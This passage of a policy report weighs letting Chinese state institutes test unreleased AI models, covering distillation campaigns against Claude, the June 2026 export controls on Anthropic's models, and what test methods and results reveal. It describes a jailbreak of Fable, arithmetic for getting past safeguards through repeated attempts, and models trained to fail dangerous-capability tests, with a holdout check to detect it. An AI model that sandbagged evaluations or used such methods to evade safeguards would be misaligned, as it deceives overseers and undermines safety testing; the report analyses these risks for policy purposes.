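| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

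Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It published its conclusions without the underlying records, and it has long supported the export controls that the accusation helps to justify. But few outsiders could know better who was querying Claude. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that February, and Google described one that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

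The US government made a broader accusation of its own on 8 September 2026. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. They allege, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

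Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists a dozen American models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, before several of the listed models existed, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. Later versions of V3 may explain some of this. The error weakens the agencies' account of which models were used to train which, but not the general charge, which companies with their own logs had made independently.

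The advisory's most important phrase for the question of Chinese state institutes is that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that awareness is a weaker claim than direction, and the agencies described even awareness only as likely. The six firms they named are all commercial developers.

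China rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to self-reliance, and the ministry told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the charges groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. It also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Even if that is true, the six firms could still have broken the American companies' terms of use. None of the six responded to reporters' requests for comment.

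If the accusations are broadly right, they support both sides of the argument about joint testing. They make it much more plausible that a Chinese developer would exploit any test data it received. They also show that Chinese developers can already query American models on a huge scale once those models are on sale, without help from any institute.

### When test access would matter for copying

Any rough estimate of how much a test could add has to assume a query quota, because public accounts of pre-release testing do not give one. UK AISI's run of the French cybersecurity benchmark took 130,000 queries, including repeated attempts. Testers also probe models by hand. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and other teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. If one institute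 spent 1,000 of those hours sending one prompt a minute, that would add 60,000 queries. A quota of 200,000 would cover both the benchmark and the manual testing.

A test of 200,000 queries is about one sixty-fifth the size of the MiniMax campaign and one seventeenth the size of Moonshot's, but it is a third larger than the DeepSeek campaign and twice the size of the attack that Google reported. An institute that saved every answer from one such test could make a serious attempt to copy a narrow skill, though not the broad range of abilities that the larger campaigns targeted.

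The length of the answers matters as much as their number. 200,000 answers come to 200 million tokens at 1,000 tokens each, or 2 billion at 10,000 tokens each, which is plausible if the tester sees long reasoning or an agent's work. The advisory's charge against Z.AI involves a figure of the same order of magnitude as 2 billion. But much of what a test collects makes poor training data. A student model learns less from ten attempts at the same question than from answers to ten different questions, and it learns very little from multiple-choice answers.

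Once a model is on sale, test access adds almost nothing to what proxy accounts can obtain. If a model is due for release in 30 days, a tester's advantage lasts about 30 days, and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model shows how quickly other copiers would catch up. The loss is much larger if the developer never intends to sell what the tester can access, such as a model without safeguards, the full text of hidden reasoning or a restricted model like Mythos, because the test might be a copier's only source.

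Distillation is hard to detect during testing because legitimate testing looks similar. Anthropic lists massive volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts as signs of an attack, and a large benchmark has both. But when the tester is an institute rather than a proxy network, the developer knows who it is dealing with. It can set the quota, read the log and close a single account. Technical limits on access can reduce the risk further.

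### Learning early what is possible

A tester can benefit from knowing what an unreleased model can do, even without copying any of its answers. If an institute learned that the model could do something no earlier model could, its government would know that this was achievable and worth paying for. Its armed forces could begin to plan for the new capability before other countries knew about it.

This advantage tends to be brief, because developers advertise what their models can do. In April 2026, Anthropic publicly warned about Mythos's hacking ability while restricting the model itself to selected companies. Chinese officials seem to have learned enough from such news to act on it. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that concern about American models like Mythos added to Beijing's efforts to protect its own models.

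Hands-on access would tell testers more than an announcement would. They could see how reliably the model performs, which tasks it fails and whether the company has exaggerated its abilities. They would not normally learn how the developer achieved the result, which is what a rival laboratory would most like to know. Early knowledge of a model's abilities is therefore a weaker reason to exclude Chinese state bodies than the risk of copying, except when a developer plans to keep a capability secret for a long time.

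### Using the model before defenders are ready

A more serious danger is that a tester could use the model. Mythos can find zero-days (software flaws that nobody has yet reported or fixed) and write code that exploits them. Anthropic therefore gave it first to a group of companies and agencies, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own systems. The plan works only if the defenders fix the flaws before an attacker has an equally capable model. A hostile tester with the same access could search the same software for flaws and keep them secret.

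Limiting queries to prevent distillation would not stop a tester from using the model to find software flaws. Distillation takes thousands of answers, but an attacker may need only one good flaw in a widely used program. A quota of 200,000 queries, or even 2,000, would be generous for finding one.

The developer also could not easily tell an attack from a test, because a defender, an evaluator and a spy could all send the same request in the same words. To measure whether a model can find software flaws, testers have to ask it to find some, preferably in realistic software. Anthropic described the jailbreak that alarmed the US government in June 2026 as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any faults in it.

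Western intelligence services have reportedly already gained access to a model through a testing body. Britain's counterparts to the NSA have said they can use Mythos through UK AISI, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA was reportedly using the model too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the agency use it in cyber operations against adversaries. Neither report suggests that Britain broke an agreement with Anthropic. But if British intelligence found the model worth having, Chinese intelligence would surely want it too, and the Ministry of State Security could ask a Chinese testing institute for access.

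Of the losses a short test might cause, this one is the strongest reason to keep a Chinese state body away from an unreleased model. Its size depends on how far the model is ahead of the tools Chinese hackers already have. Anthropic said that the flaws in the June demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. Access to a model like that would give an institute's government little, but access to one well ahead of the rest might give it a lead of several weeks over most defenders.

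### US law on foreign testers

American export law already applies to some transfers of this kind. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States who is not a permanent resident is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If an American laboratory gave controlled technology to a visiting Chinese scientist, the law would treat the transfer as an export to China.

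Weights fit this rule fairly well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a control specifically for the weights of some advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

Answers to prompts fit the rule much less well. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no underlying technology or source code. In 2016 it added that merely being able to access technology does not count as a release. On that reading, a foreign institute that only sent queries would need no export licence. The Entity List probably wouldn't have changed this even for BAAI, because it too applies only to items the export rules cover.

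Lawyers have suggested two ways around the older reading. First, the government could argue that access amounts to release because a rival with enough answers could reproduce the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts this, comparing it with ordinary software. The regulations expressly exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from them. Second, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. That theory would affect testers more than ordinary users, since testers try to obtain such answers in dangerous-capability evaluations.

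In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through the cloud. The House text is broad enough to also give the department clear power over access to AI models, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS. The Senate text covers only rented computing infrastructure.

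### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, after testing it with the government and receiving approval, according to a person close to the company cited in teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Three days later, without waiting for Congress, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

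Anthropic said that it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. It switched both models off for everyone.

Accounts of the motive for the export limits differ. Amazon had warned the government that researchers could get past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the problem. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling a model over such a finding would halt almost every new release in the industry. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this when they discussed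 the jailbreak and the controls. The suspicion is weak evidence of a Chinese breach, because it rests on one anonymous source and comes with no detail on who got in or how.

Lutnick based the order partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which the department had never used. He also relied on a rule that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for that fear, given the models' reported hacking ability, but no precedent for using that fear to justify a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world. It also notes that the letter contradicted the department's long-standing position on remote access. On 23 June, a company that used Fable and had staff in Canada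 sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An unnamed source said in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions. All of them were American, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed under the ban.

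The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

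The order lasted 18 days and applied to allies too. UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards only weeks before, but the letter contained no exception for it or any other foreign institute. The European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos and lost it within days. Chatham House argued that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence and trusted cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis. Any foreign institute that plans its work around an American model now has to allow for losing access in an afternoon.

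A Chinese institute would be in a far weaker position than UK AISI. The military intelligence rule in Lutnick's letter applies to China by name, so the government would not have to stretch it to cover the whole world. Washington can block a Chinese tester with a letter to the developer, without a new law or a decision by the testing network, unless a court rejects the idea that remote access can be an export. The withdrawal in June left that question unsettled. If an American president wanted to let a Chinese institute in, the Commerce Department might first have to license the access, and it could revoke the licence later.

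The developer would also have to agree. Anthropic refused to give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, and later in September 2026 *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

### Has China asked for access?

At a closed-door meeting in Singapore in spring 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to the company's Mythos model, and they refused, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, which summarises a New York Times report. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted the meeting as a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial exchange that sometimes helps prepare for talks between governments. The request alarmed White House National Security Council officials. American officials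 told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

The Singapore request was not a formal proposal for joint testing. The summary does not name the think tank or mention any plan to evaluate the model's safety, and the American officials only inferred that Beijing was behind the request. There is no public record of CnAISDA, or any of its members that test models, asking an American developer for pre-deployment access. The episode does show how Washington would probably receive such a request. Mythos was also an especially poor choice of model to ask for, because Anthropic was restricting access to it to prevent misuse of its hacking ability.

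Beijing has begun to worry about foreign access to its own models. In July 2026, Chinese authorities talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas use of the country's most advanced AI, according to unnamed sources cited by The Straits Times. They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. If the limits take effect, China could raise the same objection when an American or British institute asks to test an unreleased Chinese model.

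## What test methods and test results give away

An American developer can deny a Chinese institute access to its model, but it has less control over what other governments' testers later tell that institute. Testers know how to design good tests, how to draw out a model's full capabilities, and what particular models did when tested. Most proposals for including China are about exchanging this knowledge, and the risk depends heavily on which kind is shared.

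### The parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation

Testers start a dangerous-capability evaluation with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it and where an AI model would help them. They then write tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, decide how to score the model's answers, and choose methods for eliciting its capabilities.

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model could help a criminal gang attack a water company. In its threat model, the institute might assume the gang can break into office computers but knows nothing about the controllers that run the pumps. The testers build a simulated water company, ask the model to get from an office laptop to a pump, and award marks for each stage it completes. They give the model hacking tools and ten attempts.

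A hostile reader could learn something from every part of that test. The threat model records what the testers' government believes attackers cannot yet do. Realistic tasks may copy real equipment, including its faults. The marking guide contains the right answers. The elicitation notes explain how to get a model to complete the whole exercise, and the same methods might work just as well in an attack on a real water company.

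The software that runs the tests gives away almost nothing. UK AISI publishes its own, Inspect, for anyone to download, and Shanghai AI Lab already uses it. Testers supply the tasks, a "solver" that puts them to the model and a "scorer" that marks the answers, and they can keep all three private. Researchers have also published whole test suites. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, released in 2024 after its makers removed sensitive material, has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Sharing such public material with China reveals nothing new, because Chinese testers already have it.

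Public tests are also less informative. A high score on multiple-choice questions shows that a model knows a lot about a dangerous subject, but it is weak evidence that the model could guide someone through the work. Private tests measure that ability more directly, which makes them more sensitive.

### Nuclear and biological tests

US law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private person who has never seen a government file. A company therefore can't simply hire retired weapons designers to write realistic test questions. This is why the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting.

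In 2025 Anthropic and the agency found a way to use some of that expertise outside the classified setting. The agency gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, and its engineers did not need the weapons knowledge behind the list to do so. In early tests, the classifier sorted 96% of conversations correctly.

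Even a list like that would be sensitive. It shows which topics worry American experts most, and someone trying to build a bomb could use it as a study guide or a list of phrases to avoid. But China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so its armed forces would learn very little from questions about basic bomb-making. The greater danger is that a Chinese institute could leak the questions to a country or group without such weapons. Any new recipient could do the same, including current members of the testing network.

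Biological tests raise a different difficulty because much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers, and amateurs more often lack practical laboratory skill. Testers can use harmless stand-in tasks to measure how much a model helps with that skill. In 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced plans to study whether GPT-4o helped people with routine procedures such as growing cells and introducing foreign genetic material into them. The results of such a trial can show how much a model helps without naming a pathogen.

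In an uplift trial, the choice of procedures is more sensitive than the procedures themselves, because it shows which steps experts think stop amateurs. A government can still share the trial's general design. NIST has published its draft practices for measuring uplift, and a Chinese institute could follow them with tasks of its own. A full record of UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards would be much harder to share safely, because it could combine dangerous questions with ways of getting a model to answer them.

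### Elicitation as a capability

Repeated attempts can make an unreliable model far more useful without any change to its weights. If a model produces a working attack 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A tester with a program that checks whether each attack worked can discard the failures.

Elicitation methods often carry over from one model to another. The Chinese army could apply a British institute's method for hacking tasks to a Chinese open-weight model without access to an American one. The objection is therefore stronger for elicitation than for other test methods. Better prompts raised scores in the network's reading comprehension test, but that gain is a poor guide to the gain in hacking, which could be much larger or smaller.

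Chinese developers already practise elicitation every day because they build agents, sell coding tools and compete on benchmark scores. General advice from a foreign institute would probably add little, and the network's public guide to best practice already includes such advice. Secrecy matters more for specialised methods that draw out a dangerous skill, because developers have less commercial reason to work them out. When Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, they withheld their methods as well as the weaknesses. A rival that knew the methods could have tried them on its own model.

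### Training to the test

A developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model on them. It would do this to raise the score on a commercial benchmark, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it may want a low score, because a high one could delay the release. It might therefore train the model to refuse or fail those particular tasks. The model would then look safe but remain just as useful to someone who worded the request differently. A developer can also train on the questions by accident, if they leak onto the web and it collects them with other training data.

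Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI build models as well as test them, so sharing a test with either would show it to a Chinese developer. The main harm to security would be that CAISI could no longer trust a Chinese model's score on a test its developer had seen, though this would not improve Chinese weapons.

Testers can catch some of this by holding tasks back. An institute with 100 hacking tasks of similar difficulty could share 50 of them and later compare a model's scores on the two halves. If the model solved 20% of the shared tasks and 60% of the rest, its developer had probably trained it to fail the shared ones. American developers face the same temptation, so keeping test questions from BAAI would be good practice whatever one thinks of China.

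### What different results reveal

Test results range from a one-word verdict to a program that breaks into a computer.

| Result | What it contains | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the model crossed a threshold | That a capability exists |
| Score | The success rate, sometimes task by task | How reliable the capability is, where the model fails, how often its safeguards hold |
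| Transcript | The prompts, answers and tool use | How to elicit the capability, which wording defeats the safeguards, examples for distillation |
| Working exploit | Code that attacks a real system | An unpatched weakness, usable without the model |

Developers sometimes publish test results themselves. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A Chinese institute would have gained nothing if CAISSI had then told it that Astra had reached the threshold.

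Companies have published comparative results too. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI, direct competitors, tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 proved more vulnerable to simulated abuse, while OpenAI's o3 did better on alignment than Anthropic's models. A criminal could have used those findings to choose a model, but the models were already on sale, so anyone could have run similar tests.

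Safeguard scores need more care. If testers report that a model's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get dangerous help, an attacker can work out that 300 independent attempts would give about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The developer can make this harder by closing suspicious accounts, but the attacker can still estimate roughly how many accounts and prompts they will need.

A transcript removes much of that guesswork, because it can include the prompt that worked. A working exploit gives away even more, because its holder can use it without an AI model. An exploit usually loses value once the software's maker issues a patch, whereas a good elicitation method may stay useful through several generations of models.

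Evidence strong enough to convince another state also tends to be dangerous to share. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was easy to verify, because anyone could run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and watch it recover keys. The AES result was subtler, and checking it took formal proofs or human experts. If Washington told Beijing that a model had broken some cipher, Beijing might reasonably ask for proof. Sharing the code would provide it, but would also give Beijing the attack. For some attacks, Washington could partly avoid this, for example by forging a signature on a message that Beijing chooses.

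### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, so fixing coding errors would not remove them. Users have to switch to different algorithms. The companies pointed them to the post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers and which do not have these weaknesses.

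Anthropic and OpenAI made the discoveries separately over "recent months". Both promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then heard from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). At least one internet company, Cloudflare, also received a briefing, according to its chief executive.

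The public first heard of the discovery on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms.

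The public learned the conclusion and the remedy, but the companies withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Even the dates could have shown which generation of models was used and how long the US government had known.

The NSA's guidance on protecting systems may have revealed part of the secret. It told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. As a stopgap, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses that followed. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the guidance that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for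 web encryption. Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than most people. Both could be wrong, but Chinese cryptographers can read the same guidance and make the same guesses.

Anthropic handled its other cryptographic findings much more openly. It published the HAWK and AES attacks because they affected no production system. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, after showing the work to outside cryptographers and the US government. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic saw no practical break but had become "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run. The company apparently restricted disclosure only for practical attacks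 on systems in use.

Chinese researchers have also disclosed weaknesses in systems that nobody uses yet. Shanghai AI Lab announced in late November that its model had helped find weaknesses in three proposed Chinese encryption standards, and that it had notified the designers. Researchers at universities in Finland and China compiled 556 findings about the same set of proposals and credited Chinese models with helping to make 63 of them, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Some of the work involved looking for faults in software, which is a different skill from breaking well-studied mathematics. The findings make it unwise to count on a long lead, although they don't show that a Chinese model could repeat the American discovery.

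#### If the companies had been obliged to tell China

The companies made this discovery while testing their own models, not in joint testing. A duty to share such findings with China would have had to apply directly to the companies or the US government, and its effect would have depended on how much they had to share.

A bare warning would have given Beijing the verdict weeks or months before 2 December. Chinese agencies could have begun replacing vulnerable systems sooner. They could also have had their mathematicians and AI models look for the weakness, knowing that one existed. Naming the algorithm would have greatly narrowed that search.

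Sharing the method would have been far more serious, because it could be useful to an attacker for years, while a leaked software flaw may be useful for only a few days. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, and changing algorithms cannot protect messages they have already copied. New traffic will also stay exposed until systems move to new algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the British timetable sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

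Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". If he is right, only a few well-equipped states could use the attack. China is surely one of them, so sharing the method with China would have given it to a state able to do harm with it.

China would also have had a legitimate use for the warning. Its national encryption standard, SM2, relies on 256-bit elliptic curves too, so if Valsorda has guessed correctly, Chinese banks and ministries might have the same problem. American intelligence agencies might prefer that China not find out. A government that withholds a finding for safety's sake may also want to keep a rival's systems vulnerable, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

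### China's rules on reporting software flaws

Critics of sharing with China can point to a law under which the Chinese state already collects security findings. The Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued them jointly, according to Duan and Xie (2021), lawyers at the firm Han Kun. According to the Chinese version of their review, the rules cover makers of hardware and software, network operators, and anyone who looks for, collects or publishes security flaws.

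A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to MIIT within two days. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* still lists this as current law and says it covers network operators too. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and MIIT, and they may not release code that shows how to exploit it. The rules also prohibit telling foreign entities about undisclosed flaws, as Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* points out, although they allow telling the foreign company that makes the product.

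Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced where the reports go next:

1. The company submits its report to a platform that MIIT runs.
2. MIIT passes the report to the Ministry of Public Security and to China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT.
3. CNCERT gives partner organisations access through its own database. They include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau, a security company with army contracts called Beijing Topsec, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches advanced hacking attacks and defences.

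Three possible partners for AI testing help run this system. CAICT and the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre are two of the four bodies that oversee the MIIT platform, and CNCERT distributes the reports. A foreign government that wanted an official Chinese tester could easily end up with one of them.

#### Do the intelligence services use the reports?

Cary and Del Rosso show that an office of the Ministry of State Security has access to the reports. Whether its hackers use them has to be inferred, and the best evidence concerns a separate database that the ministry runs. In 2017 Recorded Future compared publication dates and concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers exploited them. By 2023 the ministry required 151 security companies to together supply that database with at least 1,955 flaws a year, including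 at least 141 critical ones. Cary and Del Rosso consider it almost certain that the ministry assesses these flaws for offensive use.

The evidence about the mandatory reports to MIIT is thinner. Microsoft noticed in 2022 that hackers based in China were using more zero-days and called the new rules a "likely" cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concluded that fears of stockpiling had "likely been realised". But Microsoft had less than a year of data, and the hackers could have found or bought more flaws for other reasons.

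CNCERT's public record of flaws in industrial control systems listed a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that MIIT was not telling the makers about the flaws. CNCERT may have been waiting for patches before publishing, but if MIIT had been telling the makers, they would have issued patches and the entries would have appeared later. One foreign company that reported its own flaws to the platform said it received no reports in return about flaws that others had found in its products.

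Leaked files attributed to the Chinese security company i-Soon suggest that China's police also receive newly found software flaws. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the files include a conversation about asking the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days from a Chinese hacking contest, the Tianfu Cup. A researcher who studied the files called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states outright that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

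This evidence documents a route from a civilian ministry to an intelligence service, which is more than critics of joint testing can usually show, but it does not trace any particular flaw from a company's report to MIIT to a hacking operation. The route may also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can see the reports, they can learn to detect an attack before a patch exists, which Cary and Del Rosso think would give them an advantage over their American counterparts.

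#### Would the rules cover AI test findings?

The 2021 rules predate the current generation of AI models and do not mention them, so whether they apply depends on what the testers find. They clearly cover a flaw that a model discovers in ordinary software. Suppose a Chinese institute took part in a hacking test and the model found an unknown flaw in a popular email server. If the institute told the server's maker, and the maker did business in China, the maker would have to report the flaw to MIIT within two days.

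The institute might have to report the flaw as well. Cary and Del Rosso write that the duty seems to extend to researchers who find flaws in other companies' code. They cite Alibaba Cloud, which regulators punished in 2021 for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software. The average flaw took nine days to patch in 2018 and 2019, according to figures they quote from the security company Mandiant. If such a flaw were reported on day two, the Chinese state would have about a week to exploit it before the patch came out.

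MIIT can learn of flaws this way even if Chinese institutes are excluded from testing. If UK AISI or Anthropic finds a flaw and tells a multinational company that does business in China, that company has the same duty to report it. Some flaws that Western testers find therefore probably reach MIIT before a patch exists. Including a Chinese institute would add flaws in products whose makers do no business in China, along with any exploit code or transcripts that the testers did not send to the maker.

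A jailbreak, a way past a chatbot's safeguards, is harder to classify. A regulator could call it a security flaw because a chatbot is software, but the rules were not written with jailbreaks in mind. The December weaknesses are also borderline, because they are in an algorithm, which is not a product, although the browsers and payment terminals that rely on it are. Verdicts and scores probably fall outside the rules, since a model's skill at hacking is not a flaw in anyone's product. MIIT could still ask CAICT for results that the rules don't cover.

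The rules would also make it hard for China to share findings in return. A Chinese institute that found an unpublished flaw in American software could lawfully tell the American company, but not CAISI or UK AISI. Unless Chinese regulators granted an exemption, only the American and British institutes would be free to share such findings under an exchange agreement.

### What withholding costs defenders

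Chinese and Western organisations rely on much of the same software and encryption, so a weakness that one government conceals can leave both sides exposed. Soghoian makes a similar complaint about the December announcement, though with Americans in mind. NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, issued a short statement that named no algorithms, and the experts who knew more had reportedly promised secrecy. Soghoian fears that organisations will break important systems by rushing to replace their encryption. The vagueness also did immediate harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge the threat, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged.

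The companies can reply that defenders don't need to understand the attack to protect themselves. The replacement standards are public, and anyone in China can adopt them. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, much of it through automatic updates. The reply is fairly convincing for these weaknesses, and governments could send China the same warning through an incident channel without revealing the method.

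The argument is less convincing where no replacement exists. Suppose that American and British testers found a serious flaw in a Chinese-made router used in offices across Europe and Africa. Only the manufacturer could repair it, and if the testers told the manufacturer, MIIT would learn of the flaw within two days. If they said nothing, every customer would remain exposed until someone else found it, however long that took. Disclosure would usually be the better choice, because Chinese intelligence might gain only a week or so before the flaw was patched.

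Secrecy can also reduce the supply of findings from China. Chinese researchers have long reported many of the flaws found in the world's software. An earlier Atlantic Council study, which Cary and Del Rosso summarise, found that some Chinese companies reported far fewer flaws after the United States put them on its Entity List. Beijing's own rules then further discouraged reporting abroad.

Each government now suspects the other of saving weaknesses for attack. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). The NSA, which breaks codes and protects American ones, knew of the December weaknesses before the public did. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws that its agencies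 find. Recorded Future says it generally favours disclosure, while Soghoian thinks it leans towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Unlike Chinese law, American law doesn't force companies to report flaws to the state, but in December the two leading American developers still went to their government first.

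## How much a leak would add, and what exclusion costs

A leak from joint testing would harm the United States only if it gave China something sooner than it would otherwise have had it. If a Chinese laboratory is going to match an American model in three months, stealing a copy would save it about three months of work. The gap between the two countries' models therefore roughly limits many of the losses that objectors predict.

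### How far behind Chinese models are

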